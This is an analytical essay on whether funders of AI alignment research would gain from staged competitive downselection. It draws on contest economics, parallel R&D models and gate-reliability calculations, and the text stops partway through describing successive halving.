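# Would staged competitive downselection work for funding alignment research?

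## What staged downselection is and how alignment research is funded now

In staged competitive downselection, a funder pays several teams to work on the same problem at the same time, compares their work at set points, and keeps funding only the best teams, with more money for each. The US Navy and NASA have both bought technology this way. It is less clear whether the method would suit AI alignment research, partly because very few funders have tried it there.

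Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check that they do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds a good deal of it. The definition in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also covers avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI systems under human oversight.

Suppose a funder wants a way to detect when a language model is hiding what it knows. The funder gives ten teams £500,000 each for six months. Judges then review the teams' work and keep six, which get £1m each for the following year. After a second review, the judges keep three, which get £3m each. The programme costs £20m in total. A point at which judges decide which teams continue is called a gate, so this programme has two gates. The ten teams are parallel teams, meaning the funder pays them to work on the same problem at the same time, whether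 they use the same approach or different ones.

Of the £20m, the four teams that the judges cut at the first gate receive £2m and the three cut at the second receive £4.5m, for a total of £6.5m. This is part of the duplication cost, meaning the money and researcher time spent on teams that are later cut or on work that another funded team is also doing. The full cost is probably higher, because the three finalists probably overlap as well. Not all of the £6.5m is wasted, since a team that is cut can still publish, and its dead ends may save the other teams some months. But the funder could have spent the money on a different problem.

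Staged downselection also risks premature convergence, which means narrowing to one approach before the evidence can show which is best. Suppose the three finalists all use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If probes fail on more capable models, the funder will have put its largest awards into a single failed approach, and the teams that were trying something else will have gone back to other jobs.

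### Grants, prizes and milestone payments

Grant-makers already select in stages, but an ordinary grant round differs from staged downselection because all the selecting happens before the work. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40m across 21 areas of technical AI safety through its 2025 *Request for Proposals*. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and those who passed then sent research plans and budgets. At each stage, the funder compared descriptions of research that nobody had done yet.

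The Moonshots competition of the Laude Institute, a funder of computer science research, is a borderline case of staged downselection. According to Nietzel, eight university teams each get a $250,000 seed grant, and a committee then chooses one of them for a $10m award to set up a laboratory for three to five years. This is a real staged cut, because seven funded teams drop out, and it is cheap, because those teams receive only $1.75m of the $12m total. But the committee chooses based on fully developed proposals, written after some months of preparation, and the team with the best proposal may not be the one that would have produced the best results.

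With a prize, the funder pays only after seeing results, and teams cover their own costs until then. The funder doesn't pay for the losing teams' duplicated work, but it still takes up those researchers' time. Prizes also exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid for a year. Under staged downselection, the funder pays even the tenth-place team for its six months of work.

Milestone payments are the closest existing practice to staged downselection, and several funders of AI research use them. AISI's Challenge Fund makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000 and, according to AISI's *Grants*, pays them monthly in arrears after the team reports on its milestones. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is starting two AI research laboratories with about £8m each. The rest of the money, up to £60m in total, depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. In both cases the funder can stop paying,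 but it judges each team against that team's own standard, so both laboratories can pass. At a gate in a downselection programme, the funder ranks teams against each other, so a team can do everything it promised and still lose its funding because others did better.

### Who pays for alignment research in 2026

AISI's Alignment Project is the best-documented public programme. It launched in July 2025 with over £15m from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and had £27m by February 2026, when AISI announced the first awards. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. AISI staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About one applicant in thirteen was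 funded, and most rejections came before anyone had written a full proposal. AISI has no planned cuts after the award, so funded projects no longer compete.

The 60 projects also work on different problems. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. A group of economists that includes Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. A team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford is testing a training algorithm whose outcomes should be easier to predict. A judge who had to rank these three after six months would have very little basis for comparing them. AISI wanted this breadth, and spreading money across problems is a good way to hedge. Downselection instead funds several attempts at the same problem, which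 costs more per problem. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, so the £20m in the example above would pay for about 44 projects of that size.

In February AISI expected to open a second round in the summer, but according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. AISI does expect to run further academic grant programmes. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the UK government has since allocated £120m to AISI for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. It is unclear how much of that will reach alignment researchers outside government.

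Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it is on track to commit more than $1bn in 2026, including $352m in August alone. Alignment research is only part of these totals, but even a modest part would be several times the Alignment Project's funding.

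Coefficient Giving's method is close to the reverse of downselection. Staff pick a team they believe in and, when their conviction is high, give it a lot of money at the start. Its largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Resolution said at its launch that its founders include researchers from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. The grant includes $108m that is unconditional and $52m that depends on hiring success and how much computing power Resolution turns out to need. These conditions concern growth more than findings, and no rival stands to get the $52m if Resolution doesn't.

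Other recent commitments follow the same pattern. Grant-makers at Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and the organisation approved $10m for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. In the same post, Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that it sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. Both shortages matter for downselection, because gates take up expert staff time and parallel teams take up researchers. If money is more plentiful than people, the months researchers spend on duplicated work matter more than the £6.5m in the example.

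Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, supports mostly academic work on why safety training fails, how to measure it, and how to oversee systems that outperform people. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features 47 projects. Three have "faithfulness" in their titles and concern whether a model's reasoning is a trustworthy account of how it reached its answer. Although their methods may differ a lot, related projects like these suggest that funders sometimes already pay part of the cost of duplication, without the formal comparison that is supposed to justify it.

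The US government's programme is AI Forge, which the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body for testing and standards. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) set out 15 research challenges in interpretability (making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people), control, and robustness against attack. The organisers will revise the list every six months. One challenge is to find the cause of failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without access to the AI system's internal workings. The programme's purpose is national security, and only some of the 15 challenges are alignment research in the sense used here.

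Only US universities and military academies can apply to AI Forge. Each may submit one abstract of up to five pages per cycle. A governing council selects some of the abstracts for a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners, who get a 12-month award and demonstrate their results to the council at the end. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026) mentions projects worth $750,000 to $3m or more. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5m, according to *About AI Forge*, on the site of GovSignals, whose software runs the programme. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects yet.

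AI Forge would be the easiest of these programmes to convert to staged downselection. It already ends with a demonstration to its funders, and a new call is expected about every six months. The council could turn the demonstration into a selection stage by offering a larger second award to the teams that do best. It would also have to fund at least two teams on the same challenge, which the published process doesn't require.

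AI companies do a large share of alignment research themselves. According to Schmidt Sciences, the leading laboratories do most of the safety research on the largest models because they have the models and the computing power. OpenAI describes much of its internal alignment work as developing methods that can keep pace with more capable systems. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5m for the Alignment Project but gives no budget for the internal work. Company managers can presumably stop a weak project or merge two similar ones at any time. Outsiders don't see those decisions, so this work offers little evidence on whether formal gates would help.

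### Why a funder might want staged cuts

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. OpenAI says it funds outside researchers partly because today's dominant methods may not scale as its own researchers expect, in which case someone will need to have been working on something unrelated. This uncertainty is a reason to fund several approaches, as the Alignment Project does, but its design includes no later step in which the funder moves money towards the approaches that are doing well.

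Coefficient Giving and Resolution both think that transformative AI or superintelligence could arrive within the next few years. If so, funders don't have time to try one approach, wait for the result, and then try the next, so they have to run several at once. But short timelines are also an argument against gates, because each gate takes weeks of writing up and judging, and an early gate leaves the judges with less evidence to go on.

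Ordinary grants rarely stop weak projects. After making an award, the funder has little reason to compare grantees, and a weak project usually runs to its end date and then isn't renewed. That takes up at most a year with AI Forge, but with the two- and three-year grants that Coefficient Giving now makes, it could take up most of the time the funder thinks is left. A gate forces the funder to decide earlier whether to continue a project.

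These reasons justify seriously considering the method, and a few funders of AI research have done so. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, set up a ten-team contest, while ARIA, a British research agency, cancelled its selection. Whether alignment funders should use the method depends on four considerations, of which the difficulty of judging is probably the most awkward. Cutting teams makes sense only if the judges' ranking at the gate tracks the teams' true final value. Gate reliability is the strength of that link, expressed as a correlation from 0 to 1. At 0, the funder might as well choose teams at random, and there are real doubts about how far above 0 it would be for alignment research.

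Premature convergence is partly a consequence of poor judging, but it can also happen with good judges if the gate comes before an approach has had time to produce results. Open Philanthropy noted that fundamental research in a young field often takes years or decades to yield usable techniques. After six months, a team doing that kind of work would have little to show judges compared with a team that had improved a score on an existing test. Duplication is easier to measure, at least in money, and how much of it is worth funding depends on how different the parallel teams' attempts are.

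Staged downselection is a contest, in which rivals put in effort and are rewarded according to how they rank. Its supporters expect the threat of a cut to make teams work harder. The threat might also make a team that has fallen behind give up, or push every team towards work the judges can see.

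## How elimination and prizes change effort

Economists have a well-developed theory of when the threat of losing makes people work harder and when it makes them give up. Nearly all of it concerns people who pay their own costs and want the prize, which is only partly true of a research team on a staged award. It is still the best place to start, because its results are fairly precise about how many competitors there should be and how to divide the money between stages.

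### Paying by rank

A funder would ideally pay a team according to how hard it works or how good its results are. With research this is often impossible, because the funder can't observe effort and a court can't settle disputes about the quality of the results. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) offers a research tournament as a way around both problems. The funder announces a fixed prize and pays it to whoever submits the most valuable work. Nobody has to monitor hours or prove in court how good the winning entry is, because someone always gets the prize.

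In Taylor's model, identical teams have a fixed number of periods. In each period a team can pay a set cost for one attempt, whose quality is random and doesn't depend on earlier attempts. At the end each team submits its best result. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) explain in *Acquisition Reform* that a team does best by choosing a quality threshold and trying until a result passes it. Effort in this model therefore means how high a team sets its threshold. Taylor concluded that each team does less research as the number of contestants grows, so the sponsor should restrict entry.

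Fullerton and colleagues tested the model on 103 students, who paid to draw random numbers between 0 and 999, with a prize for the highest number in each group. Individual students varied a lot, but when the experimenters changed the group size, the prize or the number of draws, average spending and the average winning number changed as Taylor's theory predicts. The predictions were least accurate for long tournaments with many competitors, where students tended to overspend. Drawing random numbers is very different from doing research, but the experiment suggests that people respond to these incentives roughly as the theory predicts, even when they can't do the calculation.

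### How the number of rivals affects effort

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, work out exactly how choosy teams will be. Let N be the number of teams, W the prize and c the cost of one attempt. F(λ) is the probability that an attempt falls below the threshold λ, so 1 − F(λ) is the share of attempts that are good enough to stop at. If teams can make as many attempts as they like, then in equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its threshold,

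1 − F(λ) = Nc/W.

To see why, suppose a team's result is exactly at the threshold. Its rivals stop only when they have something better, so this result is certain to lose and worth nothing. The team is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so another attempt must also be worth nothing on average, after subtracting its cost c. That attempt passes the threshold with probability 1 − F(λ) and then has a one-in-N chance of winning W, since every rival's result has passed the same threshold. Setting the cost equal to the expected winnings, c = (1 − F(λ)) × W/N, gives the formula.

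Suppose the prize is £10m and each attempt costs £0.5m. With two teams, Nc/W is 0.1, so each team keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 10%, which takes 10 attempts on average. With five teams, each stops once it gets a result in the top 25%, which takes 4 attempts on average. Total spending averages £10m in both cases, the same as the prize, so on average the teams make no profit. With five teams, each spends an average of £2m for a one-in-five chance of £10m.

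The five teams also make the same total number of attempts as the two teams, 20 on average, but the two choosier teams produce a slightly better winning result. With two teams, the winning result is on average at about the 97th percentile of possible results, compared with the 96th with five. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that two teams are best in this version of the model, however the quality of results is distributed.

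A programme with gates, though, limits how many attempts a team can make. In six months a team might manage three serious ones. Under this limit, a new rival has two opposite effects. It discourages effort by reducing everyone's chance of winning. But it also makes teams choosier, because a mediocre result is less likely to win against a larger field, and each team has something to lose now that the limit stops it from spending away all its expected profit.

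With two teams and a limit of k attempts, the equilibrium condition is c/W = (1 − a)(1 − aᵏ)/2, where a = F(λ). As k grows, aᵏ approaches zero and the condition approaches the earlier formula. The table applies the model to the same £10m prize, with attempts costing £0.5m each.

| Attempts allowed | Teams | Each team stops at a result in the | Average attempts per team | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
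| No limit | 2 | top 10% | 10 | £10m |
| No limit | 5 | top 25% | 4 | £10m |
| Three | 2 | top 20% | 2.4 | £2.4m |
| Three | 5 | top 15% | 2.6 | £6.4m |

With a limit of three, the extra rivals make each team work slightly harder. This corrects Taylor, who concluded that entry always lowers effort. According to Ozdenoren and Erkurt, Taylor's derivation included the smaller chance of winning but left out how the number of contestants changes the results a team has to beat. The omitted effect is the larger of the two when attempts are cheap relative to the prize. As the field grows, effort rises to a peak and then falls, though it may fall from the start if attempts are expensive.

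With three attempts each, five teams also produce a better winner than two teams do, at about the 93rd percentile on average rather than the 85th. Whether that is worth the extra spending depends on how much better the best results are than the good ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if a small share of results holds much of the total value. For a standard family of heavy-tailed distributions, Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that the sponsor should want more than two teams when attempts are limited and the tail is heavy enough, and that the best number of teams can be larger when the tail is heavier. They suggest that the US government's parallel funding of many COVID-19 vaccine candidates fits this pattern.

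The value of alignment research may well be heavy-tailed. Most papers make little difference, while a method that reliably worked on highly capable models would be enormously valuable. If so, short stages are a reason to fund more than two teams, mainly because each team makes another independent attempt.

Adding teams could still reduce each team's effort. In *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, List, van Soest and colleagues (2020) found that contestants work harder as the field grows if very good luck is common, but less hard if it is rare. Their laboratory and field experiments gave the theory a fair amount of support. Breakthroughs in alignment are presumably rare, so a funder who adds teams may get more chances at one but somewhat less work from each team.

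### Why two finalists are often enough

Teams differ in ability, which usually strengthens the case for a small field. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of contests. A weak third team adds little to the chance of an excellent result and reduces the reward the stronger two can expect from working hard. The sponsor's main task is then to find the two best teams. Fullerton and McAfee show that ordinary auctions for places generally don't select them efficiently, and propose a different auction that does.

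Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also favour two contestants. They consider a buyer who can't verify effort or quality and can't charge suppliers for entry, and suppliers who can't sell the innovation elsewhere. For a large class of contests, the buyer does best by inviting two suppliers to innovate and then letting each bid for the prize it wants. If one supplier is more efficient, the buyer should handicap it, because a clear favourite has little reason to try hard.

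Some alignment work fits these assumptions, since a better test for deception may have no obvious commercial buyer. But bidding for the prize makes sense only if the buyer can compare the value of the two results when they arrive, and making that comparison is much of the difficulty in alignment.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contest whose organiser knows every entrant's ability from CVs and past results, and admits only the best. To get the highest effort from any one contestant, the organiser should admit two and give the whole budget to the winner. To get the most total effort, it should admit more, though never more than about 32% of a large field, and split the money equally among all admitted contestants except the one who comes last. These results assume that the organiser ranks ability perfectly. If it makes errors, a shortlist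 of two could easily leave out the best team.

### Dividing the money between stages

Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, studied knockout tournaments, in which losers go out at each round. For equally able players, winning a match brings a higher guaranteed prize and the chance to win later matches. The value of that chance shrinks as the tournament goes on and reaches zero in the final.

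To keep effort constant across rounds, prizes should rise in equal steps up to second place, with a larger step from second to first. In Rosen's equations for equal players, that larger step is between one and two times the size of the others. If the winner takes everything, effort is lowest in the first round and highest in the final.

By this standard, the £20m programme described earlier has a weakness. Its largest awards go to teams that have passed the last gate and have nothing left to compete for in the programme, though they may still work hard for their reputations or in the hope of another grant. The funder could fix this by holding back part of the money for a final prize, or by promising the best finalist a larger follow-on award.

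Whether to have stages depends on what the funder wants more of. Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, compare a single open contest with one in which contestants first compete in separate groups and the group winners meet in a final. In their model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals'. The cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, and the contestant who makes the most effort always wins, so luck plays no part.

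If the funder cares about total effort, a single contest is at least as good as any two-stage one. If it cares about the highest effort and there are enough entrants, two stages are better, and the best design splits entrants into two groups and sends the winner of each to a final. With many entrants, each finalist can infer that the other is very able because they beat a large group, so both have reason to work hard. As the number of entrants grows without limit, the expected highest effort becomes a third greater with a two-person final than in a single open contest.

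It isn't obvious which of these goals suits alignment. If the field needs one method that works, the funder should care about the best team. If progress comes from combining partial methods and learning from failures, the losing teams' work also counts, so total effort is the better measure. Most alignment funders probably want some of both, so the case for elimination is weaker than the result about the highest effort suggests.

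Moldovanu and Sela assume that effort in the first stage has no lasting effect, so finalists start level. But a research team carries its code, data and results into the next stage. A team that is well behind after the first stage may decide that it can't catch up, even if the judges have let it through.

The other assumption is that the tenth hour of work in a day is no harder than the first. If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, which is more realistic, rewards for reaching the final can increase total effort. In Moldovanu and Sela's example with four contestants and two semi-finals, total effort is 2.23 if the winner of the final gets the whole prize, and 2.66, about 19% more, if half the money goes to the winners of the semi-finals. Staged awards do something similar when they pay every team that passes a gate.

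### How people behave in real contests

The best field evidence on the effect of adding rivals comes from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 755 of its cash-prize contests from 2005 to 2007, with 2,775 contestants. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their solutions for correctness and speed. TopCoder assigned people at random to rooms of mostly 16 to 20 competitors, so the researchers could compare similar programmers who faced different numbers of rivals.

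Going from 17 competitors to 19 made almost no difference to the scores of the weakest programmers, who were unlikely to win in either case. It lowered the scores of those in the middle and raised the scores of the strongest. Only about 5% of the observations came from programmers skilled enough to do better with more rivals. Using a model fitted to the data, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that increasing the number of competitors in a room from 14 to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points and raise the highest by 386.

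This is encouraging for a funder who wants one excellent result. But TopCoder's problems were outcome-gradable, meaning a test fixed in advance could score solutions without expert judgment. Contestants could also see each other's skill ratings as soon as they entered the room, so a strong programmer knew that extra effort would probably be rewarded. Alignment teams have no such ratings, and a very good team might wrongly think it was average and work less hard.

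Knockout sport gives some evidence on the effects of elimination. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) analysed 4,776 professional darts matches. Weaker players did worse as the gap in ability grew, even at moderate gaps, while stronger players did slightly better. Favourites also did worse when a strong opponent was waiting in the next round. A good research team that expects to lose at the second gate might likewise do worse in the first stage, for example because it spends that time preparing applications to other funders.

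A few experiments suggest that people work harder when prize money is split than when it all goes into one large prize. In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber (2010) had people solve mazes under different payment schemes. Participants solved the fewest when pay didn't depend on performance, more when there was one large prize, and the most when there were several prizes of different sizes. The differences were greatest when participants knew how everyone had done in an earlier round, which is roughly what competitors would learn at a gate.

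Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) found in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* that dividing a prize in proportion to achievement attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than giving it all to the winner. Both results favour cutting a field gradually, with several teams surviving each gate, over choosing one winner early.

Effort is only useful if it goes into good work. Brox and Goller cite a study by Gross, who found that in commercial logo design contests, some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less so.

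In the most relevant study of scientists, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a related problem among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The proteins that seemed most important attracted the most competition. Scientists finished those structures faster, but at lower quality by the database's own measures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

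Unlike in a race, a team facing a gate with a fixed date gains nothing by finishing a month before its rivals. But it has a strong reason to finish something before the judges meet, and to skip checks that might spoil the result. In structural biology, Hill and Stein could detect the damage from racing because the database has objective measures of quality. Few alignment results come with such measures, so a hurried test for deception might look as convincing as a careful one until someone tried it on a more capable model.

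### How far this applies to alignment researchers

In the models, teams pay for their own attempts and hope to win the money back. In a staged programme the funder pays, so teams don't weigh each attempt against its cost and will usually spend the whole award regardless of what they find. The funder also sets the total, so the models' predictions about total spending don't apply. Teams still have an incentive to survive to the next stage.

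Money that every team receives regardless of rank doesn't add to that incentive. Ozdenoren and Erkurt extend their unlimited-attempts model to several prizes and find that effort depends on the gap between the average prize and the prize for coming last. In the £20m programme, all ten teams get the first £500,000, so that payment covers the cost of the work, and only the later awards give teams a reason to outdo each other.

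How much a team wants those awards depends on what happens if it loses. Extra effort is worthwhile only if the increase in the team's chance of survival, multiplied by how much better off it would be staying in than being cut, outweighs the burden of the work. Suppose working most weekends would raise a team's chance of passing a gate from 60% to 70%. The members will probably do it if being cut would end their careers in the field. But if each of them could move to a better-paid job at an AI company within a month, the extra ten percentage points are worth little, at least financially.

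The second case probably fits many alignment researchers better. Researchers are in short supply, so a capable team that is cut at a gate might find another funder fairly soon. The threat of a cut is likely to be weakest for the strongest teams, since they have the best alternatives.

Many alignment researchers do this work because they think it matters, and could earn more elsewhere. A contest might therefore raise their effort less, because some may already be working as hard as they can. The model that Boudreau and colleagues fitted to TopCoder contests implies that competitors there would make some effort even without a prize.

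But commitment to the mission can also make teams care more about avoiding elimination. If a programme provides computing power or access to models that a team can't get elsewhere, being cut may mean giving up work its members care about, which could hurt more than losing the income. There seems to be no study of how alignment researchers respond to the threat of being cut, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

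I suspect gates change the direction of these researchers' work more than the amount. A team that already works long hours can still switch to a problem that will produce a clear graph before the deadline. Switching may help if the team was drifting, but it may do harm if the judges prefer whatever is easiest to measure.

Competition may also discourage teams from sharing what they learn. In Taylor's model and in Ozdenoren and Erkurt's, each team's attempts are separate and nobody learns from a rival's failure, but alignment researchers often can. If one team discovers that probes stop working after a certain kind of training, telling the other nine could save them months, but it could also help one of them take the first team's place at the next gate. Researchers who mainly want the problem solved may share the finding anyway, while those with staff to pay might wait until after the decision.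 A funder could reduce this conflict by requiring teams to publish their failures before each gate, or by giving a team credit when rivals use its code or data.

How staged awards affect who applies may matter more than any of this. A team entering the £20m programme has six months of secure funding. If the judges have no reason to favour it, it has a 40% chance of being eliminated at the first gate and a 30% chance of reaching the final stage. A strong team that can get a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving instead has little reason to enter. A funder that offers only staged awards may therefore have to choose among teams that couldn't get such a grant.

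## How many teams to run and when to cut them

A funder would have a reason to run several teams even if competition had no effect on effort. Nobody can tell in advance which attempt will turn out best, and a funder with ten attempts can choose among them afterwards. In contest models, the case against a large field depends on how it affects effort, so if effort is fixed, the only reason not to add a team is its cost.

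### Trying several designs at once

Richard Nelson, an economist at the research organisation RAND, worked out the logic of parallel R&D for the US Air Force around 1960. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes Nelson's best-known example. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs. Each prototype costs $10m and takes 20 months to build and fly. Each design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it takes another $50m and 20 months. Otherwise it takes $100m and 50 months.

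| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88m | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4m | 65.7 months |

The second prototype more than pays for itself, because it raises the chance of finding at least one good design from 40% to 64%. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1m, which makes three prototypes the best number. Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single one, but Scherer added the last row, in which the Air Force abandons a poor design and starts another. This plan is the cheapest of the four but also the slowest. On these figures, running two prototypes at once is better than Scherer's plan if a month of delay costs more than about $0.5m.

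*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) gives a rule for combining the two kinds of testing. Suppose exactly one of ten methods works, all are equally likely to be it, and a conclusive test of each costs £0.5m. If each round of testing also costs £1m in delay, testing all ten at once costs £6m. Testing them one by one until one works costs £8.25m on average, while testing five, then three, then two averages £5.15m. Testing all ten at once is best when a round of delay costs at least as much as testing every candidate, here £5m. A funder who expects superintelligence within a few years may well face delay costs that high.

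Starting with a few projects and adding more can cost less than starting with many and narrowing. Scherer considers a funder who wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods, from projects that each have a 5% chance of success. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period and gradually increases to 17 in the last, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. Starting with many makes more sense when time is short, or when early work shows which projects deserve more money.

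*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel projects when the advance sought is large, when it is very unclear which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment research clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it has cheap prototypes is less clear, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Nelson also required that the early stages substantially reduce uncertainty. In the fighter example, they remove the uncertainty completely, because flying the prototype always reveals whether the design is good.

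### What a choice of teams is worth

A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose each team's final value is drawn independently from a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A funder who picks a team at random averages 0. A funder who can see the true values and picks the best team averages 0.56 with two teams, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten, with each extra team adding less than the one before.

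How quickly the gains from adding teams shrink depends on the upper tail of the distribution. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) shows that the best number of product designs to test depends on that tail and on how large the possible profits are compared with the cost of a test. If values follow a standard normal distribution, going from ten teams to twenty raises the expected best value from 1.54 to 1.87. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best rises from 0.91 to 0.95, which is hardly worth paying for. But with a heavy tail, where the chance of a value above x is 1/x², it rises from about 5.7 to 8.0.

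Scherer simulated throwing darts at random at boards of 100 payoffs with a heavy-tailed distribution. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest on each board averaged about $335,000. If each throw cost $6,000, someone with perfect aim would throw 22 darts, one at each payoff worth more than that. The random thrower did best with 50 darts, although the results were erratic because they depended so much on hitting a few enormous payoffs. If the value of alignment research is similarly heavy-tailed, the normal model understates the case for more teams.

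### Gate reliability

Real judges score each team on six months of work, before its final value is known. Gate reliability, written ρ, is the correlation between those scores and the teams' final values. The top score is usually partly luck, so the funder should expect the team that got it to be less good than it looks. In the normal model, a team that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected final value ρ standard deviations above average. The top-scoring team's expected lead over the average is therefore ρ times what it would be with perfect judging.

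| Teams | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Ten teams judged with reliability ρ = 0.5 are worth less than three judged perfectly. Raising ρ to 0.6 would help a ten-team programme about as much as adding nine more teams.

Drug companies face the same problem on a much larger scale when they screen compounds for the few that will work in patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled this screening in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between the screen and the clinical outcome by 0.1 increased the success rate of the chosen compounds more than screening ten times as many did. They suggest that a decline in this correlation could help explain why drugs became so much more expensive to develop even as screening became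 far cheaper.

If a team's work is valuable only when the judges pick it, a funder who judges less accurately should fund fewer teams. Suppose one standard deviation of final value is worth £10m and each team costs £0.5m up to the gate. The funder should then run ten teams with perfect judging (ρ = 1), six at ρ = 0.5 and three at ρ = 0.2.

This is consistent with a finding by Loch and colleagues that imperfect tests favour parallel over sequential work. Sequential work helps because each test guides the next, and a poor test gives less guidance. Bad judging reduces the value of having several attempts, but it also makes waiting between them less useful.

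Adding more gates is a poor substitute for having one reliable gate. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, the top 10% of candidates passed each gate. With a single gate of reliability 0.9, the process had to screen 14 candidates for each good one it found. With two gates of 0.7 it had to screen 33, and with three of 0.6 it had to screen 70. The single gate also let through a larger share of good candidates. A second gate can make the final choice worse if its scores closely match the first gate's but are only weakly correlated with candidates' true quality. A second panel with the same tastes as the first would probably add little to an alignment programme.

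The funder also doesn't have to choose the top scorer. *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements* finds that when evaluations are noisy, a firm's best choice may be to launch a prototype that didn't get the highest evaluation. For example, a slightly lower score from a thorough test can be better evidence than a higher score from a quick demonstration.

### Teams that think alike

The model so far treats teams as unrelated, which is generous. Suppose the final values of every pair of teams have correlation r. Each team's value then has a part that all the teams share and a part of its own:

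value = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part.

Choosing among the teams can improve only the second part, so the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r), which halves it at r = 0.75. Even with perfect judges, ten teams at that r give a gain of 0.77, the same as ten unrelated teams at ρ = 0.5. If r is 0.75 and ρ is 0.5, the gain from ten teams falls to 0.38.

If all ten teams use probes to detect deception, for example, the funder can pick the best-built probe, but that doesn't help if every kind of probe fails on highly capable models.

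Teams can end up in this position without copying each other. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) point out that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, like the problem itself. Alignment researchers often read the same papers, train in the same few groups and test their methods on the same open models. Copies of a single AI model would presumably be even more alike. There seems to be no estimate of r for alignment teams, but 0.75 is not absurd for ten groups answering a narrow call for proposals.

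A funder can reduce r by choosing for variety, for example by taking the best application for each of five approaches rather than the ten best overall. But different kinds of work are harder to compare, so ρ may fall. Ten similar teams with r = 0.75 and ρ = 0.8 yield 0.62, the same as ten varied teams with r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.45. A programme as broad as AISI's Alignment Project has a low r, but its judges would struggle to reach even ρ = 0.45.

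### Successive halving

Industry has long used staged cuts. Scherer recounts that in 1934 DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five of them into further experiments. Computer scientists have since turned the idea into an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, which they use to choose the settings for training a machine-learning model when trying every option in full would take too much computation.

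Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyse an algorithm called successive halving. With teams in place of settings, it works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally between rounds. With n teams there are log₂ n rounds, rounded up.
2. Divide the round's money equally among the teams still in the programme.
3. Rank those teams by their latest results and drop the worse half.
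4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one team is left.

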